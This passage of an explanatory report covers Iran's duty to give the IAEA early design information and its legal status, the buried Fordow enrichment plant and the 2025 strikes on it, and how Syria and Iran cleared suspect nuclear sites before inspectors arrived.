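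But this reply depends on the Subsidiary Arrangements being legally binding, and scholars disagree about that. James Acton argued on the day of the Pittsburgh announcement that Iran had violated its obligations. Arms Control Wonk's *Acton vs Joyner* (2010) summarises his view that the arrangements are in essence contracts between the IAEA and a state. Dan Joyner, an international lawyer, replied that they may have no legal force. If Joyner is right, Iran was bound only by the agreement itself, with its much vaguer "as early as possible". That phrase could support either side, because read literally it calls for more than six months' notice, but the IAEA had accepted six months as sufficient for decades.

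The IAEA's legal adviser took a position between the two in March 2009, six months before Iran disclosed Fordow. In the *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), which answered questions about Arak and Darkhovin, the adviser agreed that Iran could not drop the modified code on its own and that its conduct was inconsistent with the Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it "difficult to conclude" that following the older wording in itself breached the safeguards agreement. The agency had regarded that wording as adequate for some 22 years before 1992, and many other states, including more than 60 with little or no nuclear material, were still not bound by the newer one.

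The adviser was firmer about Arak, where Iran's refusal to admit inspectors was inconsistent with the safeguards agreement itself. By this reasoning, locking inspectors out of a known reactor was more serious than failing to report a new one. The adviser was not considering a plant that Iran had kept secret, so the statement does not establish how serious the silence about Fordow was. The reasoning would still apply to the timing of the Fordow declaration, since Iran reported the plant more than 180 days before it was due to receive uranium.

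The adviser added that "non-compliance" had only its ordinary meaning in safeguards agreements and did not oblige the board to take any particular action. It was up to the board to judge whether Iran's conduct left the agency unable to verify that nuclear material had not gone into weapons.

In November 2009 the board similarly called Iran's silence about Fordow "inconsistent with its obligations under the Subsidiary Arrangements", in a resolution reproduced by the United Nations (2009). The board used the stronger word "breach" only for Iran's violation of a separate duty to suspend all enrichment.

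In 2010, Security Council resolution 1929 required Iran to comply fully with its safeguards agreement, including by applying the modified Code 3.1. The obligation no longer depended only on the 2003 letter or on whether Iran's parliament had ratified the modified code.

### From the 2015 deal to the 2025 strikes

In July 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, Iran applied the modified code again from January 2016. The deal also suspended the earlier Security Council resolutions, including 1929.

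The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments in stages, and on 23 February 2021 it stopped carrying them out altogether, including modified Code 3.1 and the Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

By 2024 Iran had a different argument. In a statement carried by the state news agency, IRNA (2024), it described the modified code as one of several voluntary measures it had taken on under the deal, and said it was entitled to stop them once the other parties had failed to keep their side. This argument is stronger than the one about ratification, because the deal listed the code among Iran's commitments and let Iran respond if others broke theirs. But repeating an obligation in a second agreement does not normally cancel the original obligation,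 and the IAEA still regards Iran as bound by its acceptance of the code in 2003.

Iran later announced several new reactors without sending the IAEA any early design information. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Iran is the only state with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that does not apply the modified code.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding rested on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared places, not on Code 3.1.

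The same day, Iran told the agency that it "intends to establish" another enrichment plant at Isfahan. It said the design information was ready for inspectors to examine at the facility, which suggests that at least part of the plant already existed. Iran had used similar wording about Fordow in 2009. Even under the 1976 wording, Iran would have given enough notice only if it kept uranium out of the new plant until 9 December 2025.

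The IAEA planned to inspect the plant on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the inspectors cancelled the visit. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June.

Israel and the United States bombed both Natanz and Fordow, which the IAEA had been inspecting for years. The strikes gave some support to Iran's old complaint that if it reports a plant early, its enemies learn where to attack. But secrecy had not kept Fordow hidden either. Several governments had given the IAEA detailed information about its design before inspectors first went there in 2009. The IAEA is concerned that without early reports, it has less time to plan inspections and less confidence that a country is not building other plants.

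### The rule's status in 2026

On 2 July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The agency replied, as it had in 2007, that Iran could not suspend an international agreement by itself. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on a procedure for new inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November after another resolution by the agency's board.

The suspended Security Council resolutions, including 1929, came back into force in September 2025, although Iran disputes this. The IAEA's board adopted the resolution *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) on 10 June 2026 by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions. The board's resolution cited 1929 and stressed Iran's "legal obligation" to implement the modified code. The European Union likewise told the board in September that Iran could not suspend the code unilaterally.

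On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Murphy (2026). The vote was 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight states abstaining. Russia and China can veto any council action, so *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a response as unlikely.

In a statement published by the UK government (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the board that it had a duty to report such findings. They relied on the IAEA's Statute, which requires the board to report non-compliance once it has found it. This sounds different from the legal adviser's view in 2009, but the four governments also acknowledged that the board had repeatedly delayed its report since June 2025 to give Iran more time. In practice, the board had used its own judgement about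 when to report, much as the adviser had described.

In another statement published by the UK government (2026), the four complained that Iran was still ignoring the modified code while developing new facilities. The most worrying is the plant at Isfahan. The Institute for Science and International Security, which Albright founded, assessed that Iran meant to put it inside a tunnel complex there. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats believed the same, but a senior diplomat said its location remained unknown. The IAEA believes the tunnels also hold a significant part of Iran's most highly enriched uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent.

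In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the Isfahan plant had been attacked. The agency asked to see it, and offered to start with the design papers in Tehran. Iran had not agreed to either by November, when the IAEA reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material.

That month Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not go ahead while the United States was threatening further attacks (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). It also promised to resume its safeguards obligations in full once "legal and actual conditions" allowed. On 19 November the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

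## The buried enrichment plant at Fordow

Fordow lies about 20 kilometres north of Qom, in tunnels under a mountain on a base of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Outside analysts usually estimate that its halls are 80 to 90 metres below the surface. Neither the IAEA's first inspection report nor the Pentagon's briefing on the 2025 US attack gave a depth.

Iran designed the plant for about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades, groups of machines that pass uranium gas along as its share of uranium-235 rises. The number was suspicious because the U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* estimated that 3,000 centrifuges could not keep a single power reactor in fuel, but could make about one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. The Carnegie Endowment (2009), an American think tank, pointed out that Iran had wanted 50,000 at Natanz to fuel one or two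 power stations. Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, called Fordow "a small version of Natanz", to be held in reserve in case of attack, according to Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009).

### What burial hides

Satellite images reveal the most about an ordinary building before the roof goes on. Iran built the halls at Fordow inside a tunnel, so they were covered from the start, and nobody could see from above how they were laid out, how many centrifuges they held or whether the centrifuges were running.

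Much of the work of building and running an underground plant still has to happen outside. Diggers need roads, tunnel entrances and somewhere to put the rock. The plant needs electricity, cooling and air for the people inside. At Fordow, Iran put transformers and water chillers in a separate utilities building. *Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Gen. Dan Caine credits members* (2025), a transcript from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes a main exhaust shaft with a ventilation shaft on either side.

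The rock pile gives a rough idea of how much space there is inside, but not what the space is for, since a missile store of the same size would leave the same pile. At 500 square metres per 1,000 centrifuges, 3,000 centrifuges would cover about 1,500 square metres. If the halls were 5 metres high, digging them would remove 7,500 cubic metres of solid rock. Broken rock takes up about half as much space again, so the rubble would cover a football pitch to a depth of a metre and a half. The access tunnels would add more.

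Entrances, shafts and guards are just as ambiguous, because they show only that somebody values what is underground. A centrifuge plant also needs so little electricity that its power supply would not stand out. Paul Brannan, an imagery analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security, said the Iranian military had "hundreds" of such tunnel sites, according to Global Issues. Iran could leave Fordow's entrances in view because they looked like many others.

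### When Iran built it

Iran told the IAEA that work on the plant began in the second half of 2007, but Salehi had earlier said 2008. To check the start date, *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009) compared commercial satellite images from five dates between 2004 and 2007. *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date* (Brannan, 2009), published two weeks earlier, also used an image from January 2009. The table combines the evidence from these images with the IAEA's findings.

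| Date | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 2002 to 2004 | First construction at the site, according to the IAEA |
| June 2004 and March 2005 | Two covered tunnel entrances and a heap of rock, with little progress between the two images |
| January and June 2006 | No sign of new construction |
| June 2007 | Building materials and a possible cement store near the entrances |
| January 2009 | Much more excavation |
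| October 2009 | Inspectors find pipes, cables and centrifuge mountings, but no centrifuges |

Work therefore restarted between June 2006 and June 2007. The IAEA dated the restart to 2006. If both estimates are right, Iran began at least six months before the earliest date it admitted to.

By themselves, Brannan's images prove a smaller discrepancy. The last one was taken about two weeks before the second half of 2007, although Brannan judged from the amount of material on the ground that work had begun weeks or months earlier. The images also don't show whether work began before March 2007, when Iran went back to the older reporting rule.

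The original purpose of the tunnels is harder to establish. In September 2009 Brannan, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed*, thought they were one of the military's ordinary tunnel sites, which the atomic energy organisation later chose for the enrichment plant. This matched Iran's story that the site was a ready-made emergency centre.

Documents that Israel took from a Tehran warehouse in 2018 point to a different history. *Summary of Report* (2019), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposed the 2015 nuclear deal, describes a photograph from 2004 or earlier of the site's support buildings, and tunnel plans whose entrances line up with those at Fordow. In the documents, the project is called Al Ghadir and is part of Iran's bomb programme of the time. The plant was to start with uranium already enriched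 to about 3 per cent, which would roughly triple its output, and to make enough weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year.

If the documents are genuine, which Iran denies, Iran meant the tunnels for enrichment from the start, though nobody could have known this from the images in 2009. That would also explain the quiet period between 2004 and 2006, since American intelligence judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. But the archive doesn't cover what happened to the plant after that, so it cannot show what Iran intended in 2009.

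### How Western services identified it

After Natanz was exposed, American, British and French intelligence expected Iran to build a second enrichment plant and looked for one. Officials explained in the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) that inspectors would notice if Iran made weapon-grade uranium at Natanz, so a secret plant elsewhere was the obvious alternative.

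TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure*, based partly on an interview with the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, dates the first suspicions to 2006, when Iran moved an anti-aircraft battery to the mountain. Iraq and Syria had no air defences at Tarmiya and al-Kibar. By protecting its site, Iran probably made it less secret.

The battery suggested that the site was important, but not why. Some analysts warned that it could be a decoy to draw attention away from another plant. Roland Jacquard, a terrorism consultant in Paris, told TIME that the doubts faded as governments pooled their intelligence, including some obtained by hacking Iranian computers. Panetta mentioned covert operations in the area but would not describe them. In early 2009 Iran was installing the infrastructure for centrifuges, and around then American agencies reached high confidence that the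 site was an enrichment plant.

Officials said they had kept quiet until then because, early in construction, "a facility like this could have multiple uses". But one also told reporters that the United States had known what Iran intended "from the very beginning". The officials had good reason to make the discovery sound early and complete, and they published almost none of the evidence. Still, the long wait suggests that the images had not been enough. At al-Kibar, too, analysts had found a building in overhead images and then needed photographs from inside it.

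The American accounts also disagree about why Iran reported the plant when it did. Officials at the White House said Iran had learned that the plant was no longer secret, but the intelligence agencies drafted the answer "We do not know" for the U.S. government Q&A.

### What inspectors found in October 2009

IAEA inspectors spent two days at Fordow and, according to the agency, went into every part of the plant, photographed the pipework and took environmental samples. The layout matched Iran's design information and the details that several governments had given the agency beforehand. Iran said that some of the equipment had come from Natanz and that the centrifuges would be assembled there too. Natanz, which inspectors visited regularly, had therefore been supplying a plant they did not know about.

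FDD gives a more troubling account of the same visit. The pipework in one hall suited low-enriched uranium, but in the other hall workers were removing all of it and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the cascades. The Iranians explained that they had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger ovens for heating the uranium. The pipes were gone when inspectors returned two weeks later.

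Some inspectors suspected that Iran had designed the second hall for weapon-grade uranium. Highly enriched uranium must be kept in small containers to prevent a chain reaction, so a hall fed with it needs a smaller feeding area than one fed with natural uranium. Enlarging the feeding area would make sense if Iran was hurriedly converting the hall to a use it could justify.

The IAEA did not mention this work in its public report, and it confirmed that the plant matched Iran's declaration. But Iran had submitted that declaration only eight days before the inspection, so the match is weak evidence about the original design. FDD concedes that not everyone accepts the inspectors' suspicion and that some evidence contradicts it.

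### Secrecy and protection

Burial hid the plant from other countries and made it hard to destroy. Both effects probably mattered to Iran before September 2009. After that, inspectors knew the layout and visited regularly.

Secrecy was not Iran's only reason for wanting Fordow, because it put sensitive work there even though inspectors visited the plant. Iran finished the plant after it was no longer secret, and in early 2012 began using it for its most sensitive work at the time, enrichment to 20 per cent. In the 2015 deal, Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium at Fordow, but American and allied negotiators failed to persuade it to close the plant. In 2022, after the deal had broken down, Iran began enriching uranium to 60 per cent inside the mountain.

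In the DTRA transcript, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describes an officer who began studying Fordow in 2009 and spent more than 15 years on it, soon joined by a colleague. They tracked the digging, the discarded rock, the building materials and the equipment going in and out. Caine says they realised that the United States had no weapon able to destroy the plant and worked with industry on one that could. This was the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound (nearly 14-tonne) bomb that only the B-2 bomber carries.

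After 2009, the rock over Fordow mattered more for protection than for secrecy. But it still provided some secrecy, because inspectors could see inside the plant only while Iran let them in. After they left in June 2025, outsiders again had little more than pictures of the entrances and shafts.

### The strike of June 2025

In the days before the American attack, Iranian crews tried to cover the ventilation shafts at Fordow with concrete. On 22 June, B-2 bombers dropped twelve GBU-57 bombs, six at each of two of the shafts. The plan at each shaft was for the first bomb to break off the concrete cap and the next four to fall through the opening and explode inside the complex. The sixth was a spare in case one failed.

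The GBU-57 reportedly penetrates about 60 metres of earth, less than the estimated depth of the enrichment halls. The planners avoided much of the rock by aiming at the ventilation shafts. Iran needed the shafts to ventilate the plant, but their openings were visible from above and gave the bombs a way in.

Satellite images taken afterwards showed small holes in the ridge, grey dust and blocked tunnel entrances. They showed where the bombs had gone in, but not what had happened to the machines far below. Caine explained that such bombs leave no ordinary crater because they explode deep underground. He based his description of the damage on computer modelling, and his statement that the bombs had exploded on undisclosed intelligence and aircrews' reports of a very bright flash. He left the formal damage assessment to the intelligence agencies.

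In an early assessment that leaked within days, the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's programme by months, while President Trump claimed that the sites were completely destroyed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the assessment a "re-strike report", meant only to judge whether a site needed hitting again, according to Good Morning America (2025).

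Later evidence suggests that the strikes heavily damaged the centrifuges, which spin so fast that a strong shock or a sudden loss of power can wreck them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iranian officials have said that the country stopped enriching because of the damage at Natanz and Fordow. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that the strikes knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan, as reported in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But no inspector has been inside to count them, and Iran has a motive to understate what it has left.

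It was even less clear whether the halls had held uranium. Commercial images from 19 June showed a line of lorries near the tunnel entrances. The lorries could have been taking uranium out or bringing earth to block the tunnels. Grossi, the IAEA's head, believed that Iran had moved material from the sites before the attacks. Hegseth said he had seen no intelligence indicating this.

### Tunnels near Natanz and at Isfahan

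By then Iran had several other tunnel complexes linked to its nuclear programme. The one at Isfahan held uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. ThePrint reported that it appears to have escaped destruction in 2025. Near Natanz there is a small tunnel site from 2007 and a much larger one under Pickaxe Mountain, which Iran began after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall in 2020.

Iran has acknowledged that Pickaxe Mountain is connected to its enrichment programme, but has not let IAEA inspectors in. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* describes it as a candidate site for any attempt to rebuild the programme, from making centrifuge parts to enriching uranium. In July 2026, ynetnews' *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* reported that work there was continuing while there was little activity at Natanz, Isfahan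 and Fordow. *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) found more building there that year than at any earlier time. It would make sense for Iran to concentrate on new tunnels instead of repairing bombed ones, but the images show only construction and do not establish that Iran is enriching uranium there.

Analysts still struggle to tell what a tunnel site is for, as they did with Fordow in 2006, even though satellite coverage is now far better. In *A New UGF Near Isfahan*, Lair (2026) used daily images to follow a tunnel site north of Isfahan that Iran started in January 2026. He identified roads, five planned entrances, and a small walled area probably used for storing explosives. He could also tell that the diggers had abandoned the mountain's western side, where the discarded rock was red instead of grey and gold, perhaps because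 it was unsuitable for tunnelling. Lair thinks the site is probably a missile base, but wants to see permanent buildings above ground before he is more confident.

Construction has been rapid at another underground complex in Iran, at Behjatabad, but available images do not establish its purpose, according to i24NEWS's *Satellite images reveal the rapid construction of an underground site in Iran* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Satellite images show fast construction of underground Iran facility* reports that researchers have not ruled out a nuclear connection.

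### The 2026 strikes and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA followed the damage on commercial satellite images, which showed damaged entrance buildings at the large Natanz plant and severe damage to the heavy-water production plant at Khondab, near Arak. The attacks also damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at the Bushehr nuclear power station. In March, strikes hit Min-Zadai, a suspected weapons site with buildings above and below ground. Iranian crews have since been clearing the rubble and making repairs, according to ynet's *תמונות הלוויין חשפו* (2026).

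None of these images show where Iran's enriched uranium is. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the first attacks began on 13 June 2025, of which inspectors had verified 432.9. This stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs by the agency's measure. Uranium at 60 per cent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed to reach weapon grade, so a small hidden plant could complete the rest.

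The uranium also takes up little space. Iran keeps it as uranium hexafluoride, which is solid at room temperature and would fill about 130 litres, less than a bathtub. Operators have to divide it among many containers to prevent a chain reaction, but a few lorries could still carry all of it. Satellites cannot track something so small from one tunnel to another, so analysts watch the entrances.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) reports that the agency saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the storage tunnels at Isfahan and asked to go in in early February 2026. Iran replied that the complex had come under illegal attack and that normal inspections were "untenable". The vehicles might have been moving uranium, repairing the tunnels or strengthening the entrances against another strike. The agency also saw activity at Natanz and Fordow,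 but could not confirm its purpose without access.

ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the agency and Western governments believe most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent survived the 2025 attacks. The Isfahan tunnels are the best-documented storage place. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) lists Fordow, the 2007 tunnel at Natanz and Pickaxe Mountain as other places where some of the uranium may be entombed.

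The IAEA aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check Iran's stock for 17 months. In June it told its board that it could give no information on the stock's size, composition or whereabouts. It has also had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it does not know how many centrifuges Iran may have kept away from the bombed plants.

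Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in June 2026, but on 13 November Reuters reported that Iran had still not let them return to any of the nuclear facilities bombed in 2025. The IAEA called the lack of information about the declared but still uninspected enrichment plant at Isfahan a "serious proliferation concern" (Shapiro, 2026, *UN watchdog raises ‘serious proliferation concern’ over Iranian nuclear facilities*). The same day, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that Grossi had urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors back in.

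## Demolishing and cleaning suspect sites after exposure

After Israeli aircraft bombed al-Kibar on 6 September 2007, Syria could no longer hide the building, but it could still remove evidence of its purpose. Inspectors call this sanitisation, which means demolishing, clearing or cleaning a site so that nobody can establish what happened there. Iran had already sanitised a site in Tehran, and it later sanitised two more sites.

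### The clearing of al-Kibar

Syrian crews began clearing the ruin soon after the bombing. American officials told reporters in April 2008 that the crews removed equipment mostly at night and under tarpaulins, then blew up the remains in a large controlled demolition on 10 October. According to NTI, they then bulldozed much of a neighbouring hill over the spot and put up a new building on top. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) dates the demolition and burial to the seven weeks after the strike. The public learned the location from Albright and Brannan at about the end of those seven weeks, when almost nothing of the original building was left to see.

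For a short time the demolition revealed more than it hid. The explosives brought down the thin false roof and curtain walls, but not the structure around the reactor vessel, which was reinforced concrete thick enough to stop radiation. Satellites could photograph that structure until the crews buried it.

Two governments gave the IAEA images of the ruin taken shortly after the strike. The agency used them to identify a large central hall, a cylindrical shield of the kind that surrounds a reactor core, heavy walls for the heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. It also bought a radar image. Radar passes through dry cloth, so a tarpaulin hides little from it, but this image was too coarse to add anything to the others, though it was consistent with them.

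The crews also altered the parts of the site that they left standing. They removed sections of the pipe that had led back to the river, and laid a large new pipe from the site's pump house to a civilian water treatment plant about 5 kilometres away. Syria then told inspectors that the pumps were there to supply that plant. The IAEA concluded that the river pumps had not been connected to it before the strike. (A narrower pipe bringing treated water the other way may have been older, as Kelley argued.)

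### The inspection of June 2008

On 2 May 2008, a week after the American briefing, the IAEA asked Syria for access to al-Kibar and three other places that some governments had linked to it (IAEA, 2008). Syria allowed one visit, on 23 June, and only to al-Kibar. The Arms Control Association says the delay of nearly ten months between the Israeli strike and the visit arose because the agency had not been given enough information. The IAEA later said it regretted that governments had not told it sooner and that Israel had used force before it could establish the facts. Syria therefore had much of its time to clean up because the countries that discovered the reactor were slow to tell the agency.

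Inspectors could take samples, but Syria did not give them the documents, debris or salvaged equipment they asked for, and it did not let them into the three other places. Satellite images showed "landscaping activities and the removal of large containers" there soon after the IAEA asked to visit, according to an American diplomatic cable published by Scoop (2008). The agency cautioned that this work might have had nothing to do with al-Kibar.

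The samples from al-Kibar contained graphite, stainless steel and a significant number of particles of "anthropogenic" (chemically processed) natural uranium. The IAEA (2010) added that Syria's declared inventory did not include uranium of this type.

Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. Some armour-piercing munitions contain uranium, but it is normally depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA thought Syria's explanation improbable because of the particles' shape and distribution.

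Fragments of the missiles could have settled the question. In November 2008 the IAEA asked for access to the debris and any salvaged equipment so it could test them (IAEA, 2009). Syria answered that it had disposed of the debris, which would have been the best evidence for its account of the missiles if that account was true. Syria also said the agency had asked more than a year after the strike, but according to the agency, it had already asked during the June visit (IAEA, 2010).

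The particles were also hard to explain under the American account, in which no nuclear material had entered the reactor. A little fuel may have reached the site for testing, or staff and equipment may have carried dust from the plant that made the fuel. The IAEA had not determined their source by 2011.

### "Very likely" a reactor

After the June visit, Syria stopped engaging with questions about the building. It argued that al-Kibar was a missile-related military site and that Syria owed the IAEA no further information. The agency replied that safeguards agreements have no exemption for military sites, and offered to work out arrangements to protect military secrets. It also doubted the missile story, partly because the building's openings and hatches were unsuitable for handling missiles.

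On 24 May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, despite what it called "the loss of substantial information". It relied heavily on evidence that Syria could not destroy by demolishing the site, including commercial satellite images going back to 2001 and the photographs taken inside the building. From these it estimated that the core had 843 fuel channels and could have produced at least 25 megawatts of heat, which supports Hayden's view of the reactor's size over Lewis's.

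Syria also could not alter or destroy trade records held abroad. Its Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities of barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. After the strike, the commission asked for deliveries to stop, and the rest of the order never arrived. The IAEA did not treat this evidence as proof.

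In June 2011 the IAEA's board voted to find Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action. The inquiry then made little progress for 13 years. Islamic State took control of the site in 2015 and lost the region in 2017. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Syria had 50 tonnes of natural uranium, but nobody outside the country could say what had happened to it.

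### From the 2024 samples to the 2026 findings

In March 2024 Assad's government agreed with the IAEA to resolve the old questions, and in June and October inspectors took samples at the three related places. Several press accounts say these samples came from al-Kibar itself, but the agency's report does not. At one of the three, inspectors found a significant number of processed uranium particles, sixteen years after the landscaping. Shetty (2025), in *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*, quotes Grossi's statement that some of them were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide, a step towards making fuel. Stricker and Sharawi (2026), in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, identify the place as Marj as-Sultan.

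Assad fell in December 2024. The new government said it knew nothing that could explain the particles, but it let inspectors return to the site in June 2025. On 17 July 2026 it wrote to the IAEA inviting it to inspect another site, which Syria had never declared. Inspectors found the 73 tonnes of uranium metal there behind walls, 55 of them in fuel rods.

UN inspectors also visited a store holding large quantities of graphite connected with al-Kibar, according to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026). This may partly answer the sceptics' question about where the reactor's graphite went. Crews could have salvaged the stored graphite from the wreck, or it could be spare material that never went into the core.

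At al-Kibar, excavators were digging out what Assad's crews had buried. Inspectors returned on 29 August and saw the uncovered cooling system. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi said it was "very possible" that the old government had set off explosions to hinder an investigation. That fits the American account of October 2007.

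The IAEA's report of 1 September 2026 listed the reactor, a fuel fabrication plant and a fuel store as facilities that Syria should have declared. The report also described the three related sites, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One was for uranium conversion or making fuel, another stored construction materials, and the third stored construction materials and was meant for reprocessing. The governments that linked these sites to the reactor in 2008 were right, and the landscaping was a useful warning. Inspectors visited two other locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, though they were still waiting for the sample results (Zappei (2026), *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*).

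The board closed the Syrian case on 9 September by adopting the resolution, which ended the 2011 finding of non-compliance but encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to keep reporting on it. *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the board adopted it by consensus, meaning that no state objected. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear* (2026) calls the decision unanimous.

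Some questions remain open. Grossi said nobody was currently asking him to investigate the North Korean connection further. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the board, supported closing the file but said there was "a wider story to be told", including where the material came from. Al Majalla reports that the programme's technical records are still missing and that the IAEA has not established when Syria made the fuel rods. But some people who worked with the programme have started talking. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said North Korea had supplied the most important part of the expertise and design.

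Satellites had improved enormously since 2007, but they still could not show what was inside a hill or behind a wall. The inquiry ended because a government with no reason to protect Assad's secrets let inspectors dig and open the stores. That government may have needed help finding them. Axios' *Scoop* reports that Israel had watched a hidden nuclear store called "Site 99" for two years and bombed its entrances after Assad fell. When Washington raised the subject, officials in the new government said they had not known the site held nuclear material. Stricker and Sharawi, writing in August, found it unclear whether this was one of the places inspectors had just visited. If it was, foreign intelligence had located the material before the new government gave inspectors access to it.

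### Lavizan-Shian

Iran's best-known clean-up was at Lavizan-Shian, a military research site in north-eastern Tehran. It had housed the Physics Research Centre, which Iran said worked on defence against nuclear attacks and accidents. Satellite images show the buildings standing in August 2003 and gone by March 2004. Crews also scraped away soil. They finished before IAEA inspectors first visited in June 2004, whereas Syria's crews began only after the reactor had been bombed.

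Iran said the Defence Ministry had to give the land back after a dispute with the city of Tehran. It provided supporting documents, and the land later became a park, so the explanation is at least partly plausible. The explanation accounts for the demolition better than for the removal of soil.

Inspectors found no nuclear material in their soil and vegetation samples. The IAEA did not take this as clearing Iran, noting that particles would be very hard to find after such thorough work, and that without the buildings it could not verify what had gone on there.

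Some of the centre's equipment had survived elsewhere. In 2006 inspectors took swipe samples at a technical university from vacuum equipment that had come through the centre's former head, and found a few particles of natural and highly enriched uranium. Iran said imported centrifuge parts had contaminated the equipment, and the IAEA eventually accepted that its findings were not inconsistent with this explanation.

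The more serious evidence came from the documents that Israel took from the Tehran warehouse in 2018. They contained information about a disc of natural uranium metal that Iran had never declared. The IAEA asked about the disc and about signs that Iran had drilled and processed it in 2002 and 2003. It did not ask to return to Lavizan-Shian, because it saw no value in inspecting ground that Iran had cleared so thoroughly.

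In May 2025 the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal at the site in 2003 to make neutron sources, which can start the chain reaction in a bomb. Iran rejects this and calls the documents forgeries. The agency could not trace the metal disc, and said in 2022 that Iran might have melted it down and mixed it into its declared stock. The clean-up did not prevent the 2025 finding, but it means nobody can check the documents against physical evidence at the site.

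### Parchin and Turquzabad

Early in 2012, the IAEA asked for access to a building at Parchin, a large military complex south-east of Tehran. It suspected that Iran had tested explosives for a nuclear weapon in the building. From that February, satellite images showed water running out of the building and crews demolishing nearby structures, scraping away earth and laying asphalt.

Inspectors did not get samples until September 2015, when Iranian staff took swipes under IAEA monitoring. Laboratories found two particles that appeared to be processed natural uranium. The IAEA said two were too few to show that nuclear material had been used there. But it concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals, and that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify anything. Of these clean-ups, Parchin was the most successful one that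 left any particles behind, because the particles raised suspicion without proving anything.

Iran had much less success at Turquzabad, a district on the southern edge of Tehran. In September 2018, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran kept nuclear equipment and material in a warehouse there. Iran had been removing shipping containers from the site that year, and later images showed apparent attempts to clean part of it. Inspectors still found processed natural uranium in samples they took in February 2019. Some particles also had an altered mix of isotopes, including traces of uranium-236, which forms when uranium is irradiated in a reactor. These particles resembled contamination already known from imported centrifuge parts.

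The IAEA could not tell from the particles what had been in the containers or where the contents had gone. It eventually concluded that Iran had used the warehouse between 2009 and 2018 to store nuclear material, heavily contaminated equipment, or both, left over from its earlier weapons programme. Iran suggested that the contamination might have been sabotage, but gave no evidence that persuaded the agency.

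### How much a clean-up removes

Dust is so hard to remove because even a small amount contains a vast number of particles. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometre across, about a hundredth of the width of a hair, weighs roughly 6 million-millionths of a gram, so one gram of this dust would contain about 170 billion particles. If crews removed 99.99 per cent of them, about 17 million would remain.

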